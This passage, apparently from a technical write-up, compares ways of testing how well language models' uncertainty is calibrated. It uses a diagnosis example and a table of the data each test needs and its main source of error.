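| Reader's confidence, and accuracy | 0.5 and 0.5: passes | 1.0 and 0.38: fails |
| Variety of diagnoses compared with the doctors' | matches | too varied |

The usefulness test gives the same result as the first row if only the right diagnosis counts as useful. The two models have the same information about the patients, but one model's uncertainty appears in its wording and the other's in the variation between samples. Someone who reads a single reply therefore needs a test with readers, while software that takes a majority vote needs calibrated group shares.

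The tests also need different data, and each depends on a judgment that can be wrong.

| Test | Data needed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of meaning groups | Several samples and a reference answer | The grouping and the grading |
| Expected and achieved usefulness | Several samples and a reference answer | The usefulness score |
| Rank-calibration | Any uncertainty measure and a quality score for each output | The quality score |
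| Reader forecasts | One text, related questions with known answers, and readers | How the readers interpret the text |
| Human variation | Several samples and several human answers per prompt | The choice of people and the measure of difference |

Semantic entropy can be computed for questions with no known answer, but testing whether it predicts errors requires known answers. Good results on trivia don't guarantee that it works on patients' reports.
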